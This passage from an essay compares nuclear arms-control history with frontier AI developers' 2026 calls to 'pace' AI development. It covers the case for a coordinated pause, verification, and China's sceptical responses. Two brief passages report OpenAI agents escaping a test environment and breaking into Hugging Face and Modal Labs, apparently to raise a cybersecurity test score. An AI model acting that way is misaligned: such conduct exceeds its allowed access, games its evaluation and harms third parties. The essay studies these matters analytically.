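The three laboratory directors testified during that short debate. According to Hecker, Paul Robinson of Sandia called the treaty a bad idea. John Browne of Los Alamos and Bruce Tarter of Livermore were more careful, but they did not distance themselves from Robinson, and senators got the impression that all three opposed it. Drell had worried about this in 1993. Government money had secured the directors' cooperation without making them enthusiastic about the treaty, and they could not honestly have told the Senate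 that testing had no technical value.

The laboratory directors' testimony made the treaty easier to reject but probably did not decide the result. Senator Jon Kyl had been quietly collecting promises to vote against it. Opponents also argued that other countries would cheat and that the ban would not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Fifty of the 54 Republicans voted no. For the treaty to pass, a warm endorsement from the directors would have had to change 19 votes.

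### The treaty in late 2026

The treaty enters into force only when 44 named countries have all ratified it. In 2019 von Hippel counted 36 that had. Russia, one of the 36, withdrew its ratification in November 2023, so nine countries now need to ratify. Of those nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted on the thirtieth anniversary, in September 2026, that the treaty was still not in effect.

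Testing has nevertheless almost stopped. China and France finished their last series in 1996, India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Hall records no tests since then in *30 years later* (2026), published by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. The restraint now looks less secure. The United States and Russia both threatened late in 2025 to resume testing, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny. Hall maintains that every country that signed the test ban treaty is complying.

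Some of the best arguments against resuming nuclear testing are about American advantage. John Erath, quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Experts* (2025), points out that the United States has data from more than 1,000 tests and other countries have far less. Bethe made a similar case to Herter in 1958. Hecker, who never promoted the treaty, came to think that its main effect had been to freeze China's weapons programme. He would not restart American testing, because China would then be free to test too. This reasoning might persuade an American senator, but a Chinese official could see it as a reason not to ratify the treaty.

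## AI developers who build and call for restraint, 2023 to 2026

Some AI developers, like some opponents of renewed nuclear testing, argue for both restraint and American advantage. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slower AI development and for measures to widen America's lead over China.

Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its main American rivals are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. During 2026, senior people at all five companies publicly supported deliberately slowing AI development across all leading developers at once (known as pacing), or at least preparing to do so, but none of the companies stopped building AI.

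### Earlier warnings

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of researchers and executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to developing more advanced systems. Its signers included Musk but not Amodei. That May, staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a shorter statement acknowledging that AI might cause human extinction, but Time noted that nobody from Meta did. Goldstein recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that in 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. In October 2025 an appeal to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety.

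Amodei was still wary of such appeals in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he complained that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them".

### A pause that others would have to join

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute. They wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement. They reported that Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). They feared that if this continued, people might lose control of the systems.

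Quartz (2026) describes Clark and Favaro's proposal as a coordinated mechanism for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Clark and Favaro wanted the world to have that option but did not propose that Anthropic stop first. They argued that a pause by one company would achieve much less, because its competitors would carry on. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The report cited arms control treaties as precedents but acknowledged that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* found the report short on specifics.

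The condition was reasonable, but it also let Anthropic make the appeal without giving anything up unless its rivals did too. Three days earlier the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. On 9 June, five days after the report, it released the new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### What the July statement asked for

On 28 July employees of several frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore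 asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

The statement did not ask any company to slow down, and it did not say when a slowdown would be justified or who should decide, so people could sign it whether they thought a slowdown was premature or overdue. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to hold every company to the same rules.

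*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that the user akrolsmir saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, and Willison gives 1,324. The signers included Amodei, Clark and three other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

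By one rough early count, based on LinkedIn staff totals, signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Support was far higher among senior researchers, but the statement did not represent the views of whole workforces.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. On 29 July Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* instead credits OpenAI researchers with shaping it. Either way, the statement is weak evidence of dissent inside OpenAI, since staff risked little by signing a text that their employer had helped write. It is better evidence of what the company would accept. OpenAI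 left the date open, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Some signers drew nuclear comparisons. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI systems that build better AI systems to a runaway chain reaction. His colleague Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

### New models and the lead over China

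The companies' other statements that year would have given a foreign reader reason to doubt them. In a paper published in May, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and that the task was to avoid making it "easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". On 27 July, the day before the employees' statement, Amodei called for tighter controls on the advanced chips that China needs and for a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. Part of the background was Kimi K3, a new Chinese model that anyone could download and modify and that performed about as well as the leading American ones.

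OpenAI was also promoting its technology while it discussed slowing down. Altman's talks with administration officials that summer were mainly about Astra, the company's next and most powerful family of models, according to Axios. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and advertised it as a "generational leap". Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days after that, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open problems in mathematics.

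On 12 September, Amodei went further than the July statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Altman and Musk backed him the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Altman had earlier dismissed Anthropic's warnings as "fear-based marketing".

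ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the agreements with China that Amodei thought possible. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, and the hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He argued that neither side would lose much strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared this to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

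In the same essay he asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. If companies and the government carried out his measures well, he expected the measures to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The two parts of the plan can fit together, because a longer lead would let American developers slow down without being overtaken, and chip controls might give China a reason to bargain. But the missile treaties limited both sides, while Amodei proposed limiting both sides and taking further measures against China.

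Both companies also took steps that involved some sacrifice. Anthropic committed itself, whatever others did, to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had paused parts of its model development over the summer, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It also said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. These steps are better evidence of sincerity than the essays, although OpenAI also had plenty of selfish reasons to pause and investigate after the break-in.

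### Leaving or staying

On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay appeared, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he had earlier left OpenAI to join Anthropic and was now leaving the industry. Coxon could explain his departure publicly, which Rotblat could not do when he left. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence.

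Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and largely shared Coxon's view of the danger, but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, urged safety-minded staff to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

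Amodei made the fullest case for staying on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on what the builders do, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He said that careful developers test their safeguards, train their models well, examine what is happening inside them and hold back a model when something looks wrong. Since many organisations can now build powerful AI, he argued, how each of them builds it matters a great deal. In September he had argued that refusing to build would either deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

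This argument is stronger than Bethe's argument that somebody else would build the hydrogen bomb anyway, because it includes the claim that a careful builder changes the result. But it holds only if the careful developer behaves differently under competitive pressure and doesn't speed up the race. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought they were failing the first condition. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei did write that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. That promise would be more credible if he had said what evidence would change his mind.

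The July numbers suggest what Bengio's appeal could achieve. If every signer at the three largest companies had resigned, about 96 per cent of the staff would have remained. Losing several of their most senior scientists might well have slowed the companies for a time, but they would also have lost the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision.

### How China answered

Five Chinese researchers at an AI governance centre responded to the June report within two weeks, publishing Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) on 17 June. They noted that the stock-market filing came three days before the report and the new models five days after it, and that Anthropic had expressed only a vague willingness to slow its own work. They doubted that anybody could verify a pause, since a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre.

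The Fudan researchers' strongest point was that Anthropic's reported work with the National Security Agency made a call for a global pause on safety grounds less persuasive, which is hard to dispute from Beijing's side. According to press reports, Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* presumes that the targets were China and Iran.

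The researchers were less fair about an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic expected to cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The researchers acknowledged the loss but treated the affair mainly as brand-building, although a loss that large counts against that explanation. But they were right that a ban on spying on Americans does nothing to reassure anyone in China.

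On 14 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about Amodei's essay of that month, and the spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents his reply as a response to the chief executives who had called for slowing down. Guo did not say whether China would ever consider a slowdown.

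Reports differ on what prompted a harsher remark from the commerce ministry. According to Stan, in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), links the ministry's comments that week to an American security advisory accusing Chinese companies of malicious distillation. The ministry was probably attacking American policy in general, so its remark is poor evidence of how it interpreted Amodei's essay.

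State media were more direct. The *Global Times*, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). It said in an editorial that the real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. It also interviewed three Chinese experts for an article that People's Daily reprinted as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, found it contradictory to say that pacing needs China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who had once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose product might decide the fate of civilisation becomes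 "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. He also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

A state newspaper chooses whom it quotes, so these interviews show which criticisms Beijing was willing to publish, not what Chinese experts think in general. Several of the criticisms came from Americans. The *Global Times* quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya's charge that Amodei wanted to concentrate power in Anthropic, and the Fudan researchers relied on David Sacks, a White House adviser, and the AI critic Gary Marcus. Moscow had used American scientists' arguments in much the same way in the 1940s.

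In September, Chinese critics mainly complained that Amodei wanted to keep China behind, and hardly any objected to his building AI while asking for restraint. The Fudan researchers did object to that in June, but they too focused much of their attention on the company's ties to American security agencies. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research centre, told the Associated Press that Beijing had an obvious question: if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

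None of these replies deals with the employees' July statement, which asked for an international effort and demanded no new curbs on China, so there is no good evidence of how Beijing views such an appeal. China was still engaging with AI risk despite the dismissal of Amodei's essay. The two governments were planning talks on frontier AI risks that same month, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage them.

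### Washington, the states and the campaigners

The Trump administration mostly rejected the appeals because of the race with China. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. After Amodei's essay, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The developers had helped to supply these arguments. An official who had read Anthropic's warnings about a Chinese lead could easily conclude that any slowdown was too dangerous.

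Sacks had objected to the June report on different grounds. According to the Fudan researchers, he argued that Anthropic compared its technology to nuclear weapons, kept building it, and wanted government intervention to protect its position against cheaper competitors. Xiao Qian made almost the same accusation from Beijing.

Other critics thought the danger itself was overstated. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) cited low American unemployment as a sign that earlier predictions had been wrong. This is a fair reply to forecasts of mass job losses, but it has little bearing on whether people could lose control of self-improving systems.

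Members of Congress called for new rules after the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had already called on all frontier developers to set up a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for Washington, in a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The signers of the July statement had asked the federal government to begin the work, which left the companies free to carry on in the meantime. One signer from OpenAI had cited antitrust law as an obstacle, since competitors may not freely agree to limit what they produce. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety.

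Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, thought outsiders should judge AI companies by their lobbying. He wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. This test is useful because a company that sincerely wants a verified slowdown should welcome outside auditors before the slowdown begins.

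Safety campaigners disagreed about the July statement. Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years, partly because so many senior people were willing to sign it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it played down the danger. The signers had opened by saying that a better future was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge was somewhat likely or almost certain to collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the commute it might offer. He also doubted that stronger security or oversight could contain a superintelligence that was improving itself.

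The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, responded to the statement by recommending that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to draw up guidelines for rapid advances in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Both governments could start this work without slowing AI development.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. He thought that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown by the United States alone could not be enough. A pause would be a costly signal, since the developers would lose time and money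 whatever China did. American leaders would also have to take the risk that Truman refused in 1950.

Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay. On 6 December he wrote that American companies should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He rated the chance of China joining as "very low" but added that "we should try".

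## How far the comparison with the bomb scientists holds

Amodei cited the Cold War missile treaties as an example of a workable agreement. A few months earlier, Anthropic's research institute had cited the old hotline between Washington and the Kremlin while planning for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Other writers have also compared AI developers with the bomb scientists themselves, some to support the developers and some to attack them.

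### Writers who use the comparison

Posner (2026) writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that the engineers racing to build frontier AI are raising alarms just as the Manhattan Project's scientists did, and that the earlier group felt powerless to set limits. He directs a centre on business and human rights at New York University and wants governments to regulate frontier AI as they regulate drugs, so a comparison with scientists who needed the state's help suits his case. The comparison fits the employees who signed the July statement better than their chief executives, who have the authority to slow their own companies.

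An American legislator used the history more loosely in *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, a Scientific American opinion piece that also promotes his own bills. He argues that officials ignored Oppenheimer's calls for international cooperation. But in 1946 they made Oppenheimer the main author of the American plan, which the Soviet Union would not accept.

Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, uses the comparison against the developers. He asks readers to imagine that in 1945 a private company called McBombalds owned the atomic bomb. Its chief, Oppenheimer, offers President Truman a demonstration for Japanese observers, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near cities, but will not sell one for unrestricted use. This Oppenheimer wants much the same thing as Franck's committee, but he can insist on it because his company owns the bomb. Torenberg wrote this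 while Anthropic was refusing the Defense Department's terms, and he thinks anyone who defends such a refusal must explain why a company deserves that power.

According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Torenberg works for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs a campaign group opposed to AI rules. His argument is still serious. A developer who says AI is as dangerous as the bomb gives the government a reason to take it over, and might then lose any power to slow it down.

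### Lessons from Szilard and the Baruch Plan

MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard. MIRI, the institute where Nate Soares works, wanted to know whether a scientist who foresaw a dangerous technology had reduced the risk. A clear success would have encouraged MIRI in its own work on AI, but Grace's findings were mixed.

Szilard secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, but this neither kept the idea quiet nor interested the military. He later persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results. That effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons released by fission, and several governments then started weapons programmes. Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it was far behind for other reasons. Posner credits the 1939 letter to Roosevelt with launching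 the Manhattan Project, but Grace found that the committee set up in response to the letter apparently did not cause the US programme's later acceleration.

The physicists' restraint lasted only until one important laboratory refused to join. This supports Anthropic's view that a pause needs every leading developer to take part, and suggests that such a pause would be fragile.

Zaidi and Dafoe, writing for a research centre on AI governance, studied the Baruch Plan in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found it somewhat hopeful that influential Americans had seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the bomb. They also thought the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and warned against drawing firm conclusions from a single case with few Soviet sources.

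*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, emphasises countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a post on the blog Signore Galilei, concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a world monopoly on a dangerous technology.

Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, that software is hard to detect and that people disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the history can still show what will not work. She is affiliated with a nuclear disarmament centre, which has an interest in that history remaining useful, but one of her examples is convincing. In that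 example, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals.

### Who controls the technology and who profits

The bomb scientists worked for a government that owned the weapon and decided whether to use it. They had careers and laboratories to protect, but none of them stood to make a fortune from the hydrogen bomb. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be billionaires or worth tens of millions of dollars. When their companies warn that AI is becoming dangerously powerful, they also tell investors that it is becoming valuable. This gives outsiders a reason to doubt the warnings that a Soviet analyst did not have for doubting Bethe, though the analyst had plenty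 of others.

Ownership also lets the executives offer to stop their companies' work. The hydrogen bomb programme continued when Bethe first refused to join it, whereas Altman can stop OpenAI's training, and he stopped some of it after the summer's break-in.

An AI company can refuse the government too, though the government may turn to another company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, the Defense Department cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons, and eventually reached an agreement with OpenAI that permits this use. Because Anthropic lost a contract by refusing, the refusal is good evidence that it meant what it said about those weapons, but much weaker evidence that it would slow down its research.

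### Speaking in public about a disputed danger

Bohr and the Franck committee wrote secret papers for their own leaders. AI developers publish their warnings, which reach investors, customers and possible recruits as well as Chinese officials. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, an opinion piece opposing an American race for AI supremacy, points out that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent, whereas nobody today can claim ignorance of the warnings about AI. Publicity makes an appeal more useful as advertising, which gives a suspicious foreign reader a reason to doubt it, but it also lets that reader compare the developers' promises with what they do later.

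By the time the atomic scientists could speak publicly, Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do. Listeners might question the scientists' politics, but could hardly accuse them of exaggerating the weapon's power to sell it. AI has had no comparable disaster. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Modal Labs and Hugging Face, apparently to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Most people did not feel it that way, and skeptics can easily attribute AI developers' warnings to commercial motives.

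### What inspectors could count

An atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, and in the 1940s producing either required enormous plants. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Only a few companies can make such chips, and developers train their largest models on huge numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors could record the chips as they leave the factory, check that they arrive at declared data centres and look for large undeclared sites. Baker, in one of the studies that Hatz reviews, argues that these checks could make AI agreements about as verifiable as some past nuclear ones, if governments develop the methods in time.

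Chips are not radioactive, however, so hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden uranium. A trained model is also a file, so a thief who copies it needs only enough chips to run it, not the chips used to train it.

Improvements in training methods are even harder to monitor. Suppose a treaty allowed each country 100,000 chips for training, and one country's engineers found a way to train the same model with half the computation. They could then do twice as much with their chips, but inspectors would still count 100,000. Military secrecy is another obstacle. Fudan University's researchers noted that in May 2026 the Defense Department arranged for eight technology companies to put AI on its classified networks, which foreign inspectors would presumably not be allowed to access.

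### Many customers and no obvious plateau

In 1945 the military was the bomb's only customer and the nuclear power industry did not yet exist, so Oppenheimer's board could propose international ownership of every dangerous plant without taking away anyone's livelihood. By contrast, businesses around the world already depend on AI, and the same data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and an army. A government might therefore have purely economic reasons for refusing to slow AI development, and its rival could mistake the refusal for a plan to gain a military advantage.

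Zaidi and Dafoe describe another difference, which weakens Amodei's comparison with the missile treaties. Once a country is sure it can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so Soviet leaders could accept a cap on missiles and still feel safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which making AI more capable would stop being strategically useful. If China agreed to a slower pace while it was behind, it might stay behind in a technology that kept getting more important.

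Ferguson, a historian who favours an arms control agreement with China, draws the opposite conclusion. He compares 2026 with the years when only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up, but he thinks China needs to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable to American action. His argument is reasonable, but the Soviet Union was vulnerable in 1946 too, and Stalin responded by hurrying to build a bomb.

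### Testing Anthropic's June appeal

A rival government cannot be sure of a developer's intentions, but it can ask four questions about an appeal for restraint. Does the speaker give up anything by making it? Can the speaker deliver what he proposes? Does the appeal include anything the rival can check? Is it consistent with the speaker's other conduct? Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI Builds Itself*, is a useful case because the Fudan researchers published a sceptical reading of it from China.

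Anthropic gave up very little by making the appeal, although the report gave critics close to the White House another reason to attack the company. The proposed pause depended on rivals stopping too, so a company that wanted no pause could safely have made the same offer. The Fudan University researchers also pointed out that the figures meant to show the danger served as advertising for the product. One was a 52-fold speed-up in optimising code by a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

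Anthropic could commit only itself to a pause. Two days before the report appeared, the White House issued an order that favoured voluntary partnerships with developers, and OpenAI argued that elected governments should decide the pace of AI. A Chinese official who fully believed Anthropic's report would still have expected the other American companies to keep going. OpenAI's support for the employees' statement in July made a joint slowdown a little more plausible, but the US government still had not agreed to one.

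The report also gave China almost nothing to check. Readers had to take Anthropic's word for how much of its code Claude was writing, whereas each side in the 1988 nuclear test experiment had measured the other's explosion for itself. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, Anthropic thought a useful slowdown would need trusted oversight and clear rules for starting and ending it. Anthropic's institute planned to bring officials, scientists and competitors together to discuss how a pause might work. As a precedent for verification, the company cited the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The Fudan researchers replied that arms control usually deals with stable technologies, while AI developers update their models every few weeks or months.

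Anthropic's other conduct was the biggest problem. Ferguson quotes the company urging American policymakers, three weeks before the report, "to lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". Boudreaux and colleagues expected rivals to consider this kind of proposal unfair.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for the very research it said the world might need to slow. He suggested the laboratory with the top-ranked model should stop using it to work on frontier AI and let everyone else use it. Howard opposes slowing down, and his scheme would not freeze the frontier as he claims, because a competitor could use the model to build a better one. But Anthropic could have stopped using the model for that research without waiting for anyone else, and it would have had to give something up to do so.

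A sceptical official in Beijing would probably learn more from an inspection than from another sacrifice. Suppose Anthropic stopped training in one large data centre for three months, and Washington let Chinese specialists confirm that the chips were idle, in return for a similar visit to China. Leaving the chips unused would cost a great deal of money, and the specialists would not have to take Anthropic's word that they were idle. Their visit would also show that the US government had agreed, which a report from Anthropic could not show.

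Anthropic could still train models elsewhere, so the visit would prove little about its overall pace. The 1988 experiment had a similar limit. But a government that only wanted to lull China would be much less likely to allow such a visit. The official would still have good reason to be suspicious if Anthropic kept campaigning for a locked-in American lead.

### What the builders know

Defenders of the dual position can reply that people listen to builders, whatever the builders' motives, because builders understand the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe found good evidence for this from the 1940s. Oppenheimer had to teach the other members of his board how atomic energy worked before they could plan its control. Scientists also predicted the date of the first Soviet bomb more accurately than General Groves did.

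This reply may be even stronger for AI. Bethe's knowledge of weapons stayed useful for decades, but models change so quickly that a researcher who leaves a frontier developer may soon be out of date. Also, only Anthropic could reveal how much of its code Claude was writing. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article about the July statement, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought such letters help because policymakers know how little they understand, and a credible public warning makes it easier for them to justify acting. Another was reminded of the physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons, and thought they had never gained much political influence despite having built the bomb.

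People who build a dangerous technology can also be wrong about how to control it. Oppenheimer's board relied partly on denaturing to keep reactor fuel out of bombs. Other scientists called this impractical soon after the plan became public, and denaturing never provided the safeguard he had hoped for.

An American engineer's technical knowledge is less persuasive to a rival country with its own experts. China's AI developers can judge for themselves how close AI is to improving itself. Their government also needs to know what the United States would do if China slowed down, and an American engineer has no special knowledge of that.
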